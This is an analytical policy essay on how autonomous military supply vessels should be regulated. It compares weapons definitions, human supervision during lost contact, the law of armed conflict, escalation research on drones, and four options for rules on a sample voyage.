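| Vessel fitted for self-defence | Transport | Cargo and a gun | Route, and perhaps when to fire | Yes, if the gun picks its own targets |
| Vessel that sinks itself when boarded | Transport | Cargo and a way to flood the hull | Route, and when to sink | Probably not |
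| Vessel deliberately steered into a ship | Transport | Anything | Nothing, or which ship to hit | Only if software picks the ship |

A vessel carrying food and one carrying crated missiles may run identical software. Even if the missiles would choose their own targets after launch, nobody has activated them. Carrying them does not make the vessel a weapon, but it is a good reason for stricter orders, because a fire or capture would be far more serious.

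A launch container can be an autonomous weapon even if a person orders it to fire. An officer who orders a missile fired at a particular frigate has chosen the target, but one who permits the container to fire at any enemy warship within 50 miles has only switched on an autonomous weapon. The GGE's draft covers the second case, because a weapon still fits its description if a person sets the parameters of the target. A container with its automatic mode switched off is still subject to the Pentagon's review, because the directive includes weapons that have both modes.

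### Relays, guns and rams

A supply vessel's radar might pick up an enemy ship and pass its position to a destroyer, whose crew decides whether to fire. In that case, the supply vessel has not selected a target. But if software elsewhere used the position to choose a target and launch a missile, with no human decision in between, the whole network would be an autonomous weapon system and the supply vessel would be part of it. CSIS favours treating a "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

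Such networks may become more common. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Reviewing each piece of equipment separately could miss how the pieces work together. For example, a September 2026 memorandum on defence against drones exempts passive sensors from extensive legal review because they are not weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The exemption is sensible for a camera alone, but much less so for one that feeds data to an automatic launcher.

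The problem of lost contact arises again if the vessel carries a self-defence gun that shoots down drones by itself while an operator watches. The Pentagon exempts such a gun from senior review only if the operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The operator cannot do that during radio silence or jamming, so the exemption no longer seems to apply. The commander would have to switch the gun off for that part of the voyage, when the vessel may need it most, or get senior approval to leave it on.

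Supervision can also fail while the link works. A drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour covers 3 kilometres in 72 seconds, but an operator busy with another vessel might need three minutes to understand an alert. By then the gun would have fired or the drone would have struck. The exemption covers only equipment targets, so a gun that fired automatically at people climbing aboard would need the full review.

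A vessel that can sink itself is harder to classify. The GGE's draft lists self-destruct mechanisms among the ways to keep an autonomous weapon under control, so having one does not make a vessel a weapon. Opening a valve to sink the vessel uses force only against its own hull, though it could drown someone below deck. An explosive charge set off by footsteps is much closer to a mine. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence or touch can trigger, and the ban might well cover such a charge.

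A ship used to ram another ship is a weapon even if it carries no payload. If an operator steers it, it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target, but it meets the decision test if software makes that choice. The directive excludes an "unarmed platform", but applying that exclusion to a cargo ship without guns is a strained reading once its owner has decided to use it for ramming.

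The capability standard from the UN talks has the opposite weakness, because almost any self-steering ship could hit another if someone changed its instructions. The formula that keeps a vessel a mile from a freighter would steer it into the freighter just as well if the target distance were set to zero. A workable standard would have to count only what the installed software can do without being reprogrammed.

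### One ship, several payloads

The same Navy MUSV could deliver two containers of water on Monday, carry radar equipment on Wednesday and leave port with missile launchers on Friday. Its hull would be the same each time, and its navigation software might be too, so neither can determine the vessel's status. Monday's trip is transport, but Friday's involves a weapon, which is autonomous only if its targeting software can choose what to attack.

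The Army's supply craft could have the same problem. The ARV-S and the second-phase MUSV are meant to carry containers of the same size, so a launcher that fits one could also fit on the other's deck. The launcher would still need electrical power, a data link and room for the missile's exhaust. The Army has not announced any plan to arm its supply craft this way.

A navy has to approve each combination of ship, container and software, and change the vessel's orders when its payload changes. A ship carrying water may be right to continue its voyage after losing its communications link, but a ship carrying a launcher might do better to lock its weapons and head for a friendly escort. If the crane crew swaps the containers and nobody updates the lost-link plan, the armed ship will still have the orders written for carrying water.

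### What an outsider can see

From a ship or an aircraft, a closed container holding a launcher looks much like one holding water. How low the vessel floats also reveals little about its cargo. If its waterline encloses 250 square metres, every 2.6 tonnes of load sinks it by about a centimetre. If two launchers together weighed 20 tonnes less than two containers of water, the vessel would float about 8 centimetres higher with the launchers, which nobody could measure in two-metre waves.

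An opposing commander might learn more from satellite pictures of the loading, extra cables and cooling equipment, or the company the vessel keeps. Suppose that one in five MUSVs carries launchers, and that destroyers escort 60% of those but only 20% of the ones with cargo. The chance that an escorted MUSV is armed is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43

The escort more than doubles the suspicion, but the ship is still more likely to be carrying cargo.

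An inspector who could open the container would recognise a launcher but could not see whether it selects its own targets. That may depend on a software setting, which someone could change after the inspection. The decision test, on which all three definitions rely, is therefore the hardest for an outsider to apply.

People have died before because of this kind of uncertainty. In November 1941 the German raider *Kormoran*, disguised as a Dutch merchant ship, sank the Australian cruiser HMAS *Sydney*, which had come close to check its identity. All 645 people on board *Sydney* died. A commander who fears hidden weapons has good reason to keep away or fire from a distance, but firing could also kill the crew of an ordinary container ship.

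### Marking, inspection and separate fleets

An enemy would have little reason to believe a "cargo only" label painted on a hull, since the navy could load missiles the next day. The label might still reassure passing merchant crews, and painting it would cost almost nothing.

Inspection works better when the armed force that owns the vessel does it. Its inspectors could check and seal each container at the pier and record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Foreign inspectors would need an agreement first, because auxiliaries are immune from search by other states.

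Even then, sampling would provide only limited evidence. Suppose 30 ships carry 60 containers, six of which hold launchers. Inspectors who opened ten at random would have a 68% chance of finding at least one launcher. If they found none, the fleet could still have all six, and the result would be out of date once a crane moved another container.

Visible design differences would last longer. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never formally entered into force, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on "functionally related observable differences" to tell which bombers could carry certain cruise missiles. These were visible features that affected what the aircraft could do. A supply vessel might have a fixed roof over its cargo deck that no missile could be launched through. Soldiers would then have to unload it from the side or stern, which would be awkward on a beach without a crane.

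A separate supply fleet would make such features practical but reduce flexibility. If a navy needs at most 20 vessels for cargo and at most 20 for weapons, but never more than 30 altogether, it must buy 40 vessels for separate fleets and only 30 if each vessel can do either job. At the MUSV's average price of $40 million, the ten extra vessels would cost $400 million. The Marine Corps' ALPVs already form a partly separate fleet because of their shape and small loads. Separation would help most in a crisis before any fighting, when an opponent might mistake a water delivery for a missile deployment. Once war begins, the opponent may lawfully attack both supply vessels and armed ones.

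### Unarmed does not mean protected

In an armed conflict, forces may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon uses essentially the same test. A vessel bringing water and ammunition to a fighting unit clearly helps that unit fight. Naval auxiliaries generally meet the test, so an enemy may attack them without warning outside neutral waters.

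A hired merchant ship is a harder case, because it is a military objective only through its use or intended use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to ordinary passengers. An autonomous freighter might carry ammunition on one voyage and furniture on the next, and an attacker has to establish which it is carrying. For this reason the ICRC wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and tanks. An earlier draft of the UN text included that limit, but the version that went to delegates in July 2026 left it out.

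Cargo can occasionally protect a ship. Under the Second Geneva Convention, a ship chartered to carry only medical equipment for the wounded and sick may sail safely if the enemy has received and approved the details of its voyage. A ship that carries blood alongside ammunition, or carries it secretly, gets no such protection. Food for soldiers is open to attack, but the 1977 protocol forbids attacks meant to deny civilians the food they need. If the vessel also carries food for the islanders, the attacker has to take them into account.

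### What changes when nobody is aboard

The absence of a crew mainly affects proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Having no crew does not make an unlawful target lawful. Many auxiliaries have civilian mariners, and lawyers disagree about how much weight to give their deaths when they have chosen to work aboard a military target. That question does not arise if the vessel is uncrewed, but the attacker must still consider harm to other civilians, such as people on a fishing boat alongside, villagers near a fuel spill, or dockworkers unloading the containers.

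An attacker must also take feasible precautions, and cannot assume that a vessel is empty because its type usually is. A civilian technician may be aboard, or the vessel may have picked up survivors. A pilot who sees people on deck has to reconsider the attack, but a missile already in flight may have no means of responding to their presence. This is one reason the ICRC wants people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time.

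Surrender also works differently for a vessel without a crew. A crew can stop the engines, lower the flag and put up their hands. The law forbids killing people who have surrendered, but that protection does not extend to machines. Operators ashore could offer to surrender the vessel by radio, but an enemy might suspect a trick, particularly if the vessel could still sink itself or ram a ship that came close.

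With fewer lives at stake, commanders may find it easier to order an attack on a supply vessel. Their lawyers would have less to weigh, and their governments might expect a milder response. Vessels designed to spare sailors could therefore lead to more attacks on supplies, and each loss would leave the unit on the island as short of supplies as if a crew had died too.

People who operate a supply vessel remotely can still be lawful targets. A military remote operations centre is a military objective, and soldiers working there may lawfully be attacked anywhere outside neutral territory. Civilian contractors are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC counted driving ammunition to a firing position at the front as direct participation, but not driving it from a factory to a port. By that reasoning, a contractor in Hawaii who steers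 a vessel carrying missiles to a contested beach could lose protection for as long as the job lasts, while a colleague monitoring another vessel as it crosses the open ocean might keep it.

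## Should autonomy in logistics face lighter rules than autonomy in weapons?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior approval for a gun that selects its own targets, but not for an autonomous vessel that carries ammunition to a contested beach with nobody in contact with it. Whether that difference makes sense depends on why people want human control over weapons.

### The argument by premise

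The case for lighter rules has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People demand strict human control over autonomous weapons because those weapons decide whom to kill.
2. A supply vessel makes no such decision.
3. The demand for strict human control therefore does not carry over to supply vessels.

American defence officials apply this reasoning when they exclude unarmed platforms from the directive. The Army's publicity for its supply craft goes further, with Jones predicting that uncrewed boats and aircraft will soon work together "without the need for constant human oversight".

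Campaigners against autonomous weapons base their demands on the first premise. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). These demands do not cover a boat carrying drinking water, but the coalition campaigns only about weapons, so this does not mean it favours lighter rules for such boats.

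The conclusion that autonomy in logistics should face lighter rules follows only if decisions about killing are the sole reason for strict control. Critics of autonomous weapons usually give three reasons: the weapon may strike the wrong target, nobody may be answerable when it does, and leaving a life-and-death decision to a machine offends human dignity. Only the dignity objection depends on a machine choosing to kill someone. The ICRC's warning that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit is about safety. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's war crimes is about accountability.

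Safety and accountability matter for a cargo vessel too. In the imagined collision in the strait, three fishermen ended up in the water and four people ashore shared responsibility, although the vessel's software had not targeted anyone. Ethicists have also called for human control over systems other than weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their two conditions to apply to self-driving cars as well.

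Lawyers who write about uncrewed ships worry mostly about matters outside weapons law. Global ECCO describes a debate among legal scholars over whether an uncrewed platform is legally a vessel, which affects its right to sail freely. Mariners' objections also apply to unarmed ships. An article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, states that professional mariners "have been conditioned not to trust automation". In a 2018 survey by the Nautilus Federation, an alliance of maritime unions, more than four in five respondents considered uncrewed, remotely controlled merchant ships a threat to safety at sea. Many respondents had a personal stake because they also feared for their jobs, but a heavy ship poses the same danger to a fishing crew whether a company or a navy owns it.

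The second premise is true in a narrow sense, because a supply vessel's software does not select anyone to kill. But it does control how much room the vessel leaves a fishing boat and whether it stops after an impact. Most people see a moral difference between aiming at someone and exposing them to a risk. The law therefore punishes a careless driver less than a murderer, but it still requires drivers to have a licence.

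The premise may also hold for one voyage but not the next, because a MUSV can carry missile launchers instead of cargo. Any lighter rules would have to stop applying once launchers replaced the cargo.

A weaker conclusion survives these objections. Human dignity does not require a person to approve each of a cargo vessel's manoeuvres. The supervision needed for safety depends on the danger, which varies along the route. People must still be fully accountable for the harm the vessel causes, because the family of a drowned fisherman has as much right to know who was responsible as the family of someone killed by a missile.

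### Saving crews

Supporters of uncrewed supply also argue that it saves lives. Brigadier General Upton, who directs the Army team behind the Pearl Harbor demonstration, told Jones that the service would move thousands of pounds of cargo "without risking a single Soldier".

Protecting sailors is a good reason to take crews off ships, but a weaker reason to relax the rules for the ships that replace them. Requiring an operator in Hawaii to watch a vessel in a strait does not put anyone back aboard. Rules lead to deaths only if they delay the vessels or prompt commanders to send crewed ships instead. For example, if a rule prohibited radio silence on uncrewed voyages, a commander who needed to stay hidden might send a crew.

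Much depends on whether there is a war, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a crewed landing craft carries 13 people and the enemy sinks it on one voyage in 50, killing everyone aboard. The average loss is 13/50, or 0.26 lives per voyage. Suppose its uncrewed replacement has a 1.1% chance of a collision, the upper limit calculated earlier for Saronic's software if its record included one collision, and each collision kills three fishermen. The average loss is then 0.033 lives, about an eighth as much.

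The two harms are equal if the enemy sinks a crewed vessel on about one voyage in 400. Crewed ships also have collisions, so the true break-even point is lower. In peacetime the chance of an enemy sinking the vessel is close to zero, and the people most at risk are those on other boats, who have not agreed to take part. Saving crews is therefore a strong argument for accepting some extra risk of accidents in war, but not during trials and training.

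### From cargo to combat

A third argument is for stricter rules. If navies use cargo voyages to develop software, train operators and get used to trusting uncrewed ships, lightly regulated logistics could become how armed vessels enter service.

Events in 2026 show how small the step from logistics to combat can be. Saronic, which is building the Marine Corps' new ALPV, also makes the Corsair, a 24-foot boat that can carry 1,000 pounds and is meant for logistics, security and surveillance. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) reports that a Corsair rescued two Army aviators in June after their helicopter crashed off Oman. On 12 July, three Corsairs struck a maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas, the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat.

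A method for delivering supplies can also deliver weapons. In July 2026 a Ukrainian boat beached itself on the Kinburn Spit, in southern Ukraine, and landed a ground robot armed with a gun, according to an article by the journalist David Axe for CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The boat had to do much the same thing as the one in the U.S. Army's supply demonstration at Pearl Harbor, and the two landings differed mainly in what the ground vehicle carried. There is no sign that the Ukrainians copied the Army's demonstration.

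Leidos, which designed the first ALPV, also built the Seahawk. SlashGear's *US Navy Deploys First Strike Group Equipped With A 'Large-Size' Drone Ship* (2026) reports that the Seahawk left with an American aircraft carrier's escort group on 14 October 2026, and that the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, described the advantage as "having more guns out there".

These cases show that companies and navies reuse boats and software across roles, but they do not show that cargo work comes first. Saronic won its ALPV agreement four months after its boats had attacked Bandar Abbas, so in that case the technology seems to have spread from combat to logistics. Defenders of lighter rules can also point out that adding target-selection software would bring a vessel under the Pentagon's directive and trigger a senior review. They might add that supply missions are a good way to find faults before anyone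 arms the vessels.

The last point is persuasive, as long as nobody treats experience with cargo as evidence about weapons. An officer who has sent 50 supply vessels through radio silence without an accident may feel ready to send an armed one. But by the rule of thumb used earlier for test hours, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/50, or 6%, and those voyages didn't test how well software chooses targets.

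The directive's review would examine the weapon but might miss habits that operators and commanders formed on cargo runs. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a research summary from a non-profit that advises the US government, warns that operators may receive less scrutiny when a mission puts no personnel at risk. A navy that let one person watch 24 water deliveries might struggle to require one person per vessel when the containers held missiles.

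### Experiments on drones and escalation

With no sailors at risk, a government may send supply vessels into more dangerous waters, and an opponent may be quicker to fire on them. The GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents it as an advantage that uncrewed systems could let naval forces take greater operational risks. The effect on peace depends on whether any extra incidents lead to wider fighting.

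The best evidence comes from aircraft. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Teams of three to five acted as planning cells at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries, one of which had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned players to one of two versions of the story. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

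None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They chose measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes. If aircraft type made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three crewed-aircraft teams would be 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg treats the games mainly as evidence of how people reason, because seven games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

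The players' discussions help explain the result. One player on a drone team joked about sending Katunia a bill, and the same team agreed that it would not go to war over a Predator. But the drone teams were more worried than Lin-Greenberg had expected about inviting further attacks by doing nothing.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the crewed aircraft's pilot had been rescued or captured alive. Deaths alone therefore do not explain the difference.

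*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, an earlier survey published in 2017 by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covered the whole chain of events in a territorial dispute. The respondents were 259 members of the American public, 656 people with an interest in defence and 263 people in India. Half of each group read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The table gives the share of the American public who approved of each step.

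| Step | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send the aircraft into the disputed area | 52% | About 42% |
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the next one the other side sends | 23% | 64% |

Suppose, for illustration, that these shares were the chances of governments taking each step. A drone would be sent and shot down in 0.52 × 0.72, or 37%, of disputes, compared with 19% for a crewed aircraft. Retaliation would follow in 8.6% of disputes with drones and 12.1% with crewed aircraft. Drones would lead to about twice as many shoot-downs but almost a third fewer retaliations. A rise from 23% to 32% in the last row would be enough to erase this advantage.

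Lin-Greenberg (2025) uses wargames, surveys and historical cases in *The Remote Revolution* to reach a similar conclusion, which the book describes as "more but milder conflicts" (quoted in Schleusener, *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*).

No independent team appears to have repeated the wargames, but researchers have retested a related claim, that people are more willing to support force if drones carry it out. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) is among the works that reported this effect. McDonald and Walsh (2020) found no difference in support between attacks with drones and attacks with ground troops. Their finding casts doubt on the claim, but they did not test how officers react to losing a drone.

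Accidents involving autonomous systems may provoke a harsher reaction than accidents caused by people. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, surveyed American national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation more justified if the weapon used AI than if only humans had operated it. If people react similarly to ships, a government whose autonomous cargo vessel rammed a foreign patrol boat might find its apology less readily accepted than if a tired helmsman had been to blame. The study was about weapons, so this is only a possibility.

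### From aircraft to supply ships

In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* (2023), Jonathan Panter, a former US Navy officer, warns against applying these lessons wholesale to the sea. For years, many ships will carry small crews some of the time, so an attacker may wrongly believe that a vessel is empty. Ships also stay at sea much longer than aircraft stay in the air. If a ship fails, its owner may wait weeks to examine it and learn whether the cause was a fault or an enemy's cyberattack. Dunley, in *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty?* (2024), similarly finds that neither operators nor adversaries have a settled view of what an uncrewed vessel represents.

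A supply vessel also differs from a reconnaissance drone in that people are waiting for its cargo. In the wargames, one player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". A commander would be unlikely to say that of a vessel carrying the only water on its way to a dry island. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken when repeated losses damage a force's ability to operate, which could happen quickly to a unit that depends on a few deliveries. Such losses might well raise support for retaliation above 32%, the level at which the advantage in the CNAS figures disappears.

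Price is probably less important. The Predator cost about $4 million, a tenth of the average price of the Navy's new MUSVs. But when Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump emphasised that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

An enemy can also capture a ship whole, which gives its owner a reason to fight for it. In September 2026 American forces destroyed two small Iranian boats that they said were trying to take a Saildrone, according to Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026). Iranian state media reported an attack on two fishing boats in the area and said that several fishermen were missing. The incident shows that a navy may use deadly force to defend a boat with nobody aboard and, by the military's own account, no sensitive technology. It does not show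 whether defending an uncrewed boat could start a war, because the two countries had already been at war for more than six months.

Nationality may also matter. Indian respondents in the CNAS survey were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone, and the type of aircraft made no statistically significant difference to their answers. Lin-Greenberg's players and officers were all from the American side. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how a Chinese commander would respond to the loss of a supply vessel, or to the arrival of an American one.

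Panter also describes a tactic for a crisis, in which a government could send an uncrewed ship to run a blockade with no means of recalling it, so that the other side had to fire first or let it through. The opponent could not tell whether the ship was really beyond recall or only keeping radio silence. The tactic would suit supply vessels unusually well, because firing on a ship carrying food would look worse.

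The danger comes from the decision to send the vessel, so having an operator watch it more closely would not help. The remedy is to have someone senior make that decision. Schleusener, writing about lethal force, proposes a named human decision-maker for every action and laws that lapse after two years unless Congress renews them. A navy could apply the first idea to supply ships by requiring the same rank of officer to approve a peacetime voyage through disputed waters whether or not the ship has a crew.

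### Declarations that reach beyond weapons

Several international documents already cover military AI that is not part of a weapon. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It applies to military AI in general, including payroll software, so it also covers autonomous supply vessels. Endorsing states agree that senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", including but not limited to weapons. They also agree to test systems throughout their working lives and to be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

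NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, also apply to all defence applications. They cover lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, bias and "governability", which includes being able to switch a system off. Nobody ashore can switch off a vessel under radio silence. A navy could still claim to comply if the software monitored itself and stopped when something went wrong, but the principles do not specify whether that is enough.

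The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, have a similarly broad scope. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document, and the United States and China did not. In a December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain, the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, so logistics falls within that focus.

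These documents are not legally binding, and none sets a measurable standard for an uncrewed ship. They are relevant here mainly because they show that many governments accept that military AI needs some oversight even when it does not choose targets. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, by the political scientist Ingvild Bode, lists logistics, recruitment, intelligence and targeting as tasks with different levels of risk. These differences are a reason to set different rules for each task, but not to exempt logistics.

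### The Geneva talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are narrower. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members held a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. The members gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

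Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal treaty negotiations also failed. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Russian objections over procedure had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report.

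Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Some observers and former military officers now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Governments negotiated the ban on anti-personnel landmines this way in the 1990s, though the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

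None of these outcomes is likely to affect supply vessels much. The description that the experts agreed in September does not cover cargo boats. A future treaty could stop a navy from fitting an uncrewed ship with certain weapons, but national rules would probably still govern how the ship navigates, how much work its operators have and how it behaves when out of contact.

### Four options on the example voyage

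Governments could leave supply vessels without special rules, voluntarily apply the MASS Code's standards, scale the rules to the risk of each function, or set one standard for all military autonomy. The table shows what each option could require on the 1,600-mile voyage to the island and back. The last column assumes a strict standard that requires a senior review of the software and a person able to intervene at all times.

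| Stage | No special rules | MASS Code by choice | Scaled to risk | One strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sailing | Navy's own procedures | Master approves the plan | Senior officer approves if cargo or area is high-risk | Senior officials have reviewed the software |
| Open ocean | Software steers | Operator able to take over | Software steers within preset limits | One operator per vessel |
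| Busy strait | Software steers under the COLREGs | Operator able to take over | One operator per vessel | One operator per vessel |
| Planned radio silence | Allowed | No provision for it | Allowed away from people, on orders that expire | Forbidden |
| Landing | Commander decides how | Operator able to take over | A person confirms, and people on the beach can stop the engines | Same as under scaled rules |
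| After an accident | Records the navy chose to keep | At least 30 days of records | Same records, and a named officer answers | Same records, and a new review |

Without special rules, the COLREGs, the duty to rescue and the contract with the manufacturer would still apply to the vessel. These might be enough for a few prototypes. But in the imagined collision, a warning about wooden boats never reached the commander, and none of these rules would have required anyone to pass it on.

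The MASS Code would fill much of that gap. It already has provisions for handovers, staffing, records and a responsible master, and a navy could adopt them without waiting for a treaty. Planned radio silence is again the difficulty. A navy could write an exception for it, but would then have no guidance for the part of the voyage where control is hardest.

A single strict standard would be simple and hard to evade, but expensive. With 24 vessels at sea, it would require 24 operators on duty at all times, or 72 a day in eight-hour watches. Suppose instead that, under rules scaled by risk, each vessel needs an operator's full attention for six hours in the strait each way and 1.5 hours of direct steering. That is 13.5 hours out of 133, so 24 vessels would need an average of 2.4 operators on duty, plus reserves for when several vessels need help at once. A single standard could also be loose,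 such as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the Pentagon requires for weapons. But someone would then have to decide what was appropriate at each stage, which amounts to scaling the rules by risk.

Rules scaled to the danger at each stage suit the voyage best, because the danger depends on more than the strength of the communications link. Suppose that during radio silence in the open ocean, the software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, three people are within reach of the vessel, and nobody can correct the mistake. The expected harm is 0.0003 lives. At the beach, suppose the chance of an error is 1 in 1,000, 20 soldiers are close to the hull, and an operator with a working link catches half of the errors. The expected harm is 0.01 lives, more than 30 times as high, even though an operator is in contact.

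This option depends on someone grading the risks, and a navy short of operators has a reason to grade them low. Officials outside the programme could set the grades instead, and treat a voyage as high-risk if the vessel carried weapons, passed through disputed waters in peacetime or ended its trip where people were present. A change of payload or a major software update would cancel the old grade. None of this needs international agreement. The Marine Corps could start with the ALPV, since it is still working out how to staff and operate the boat.
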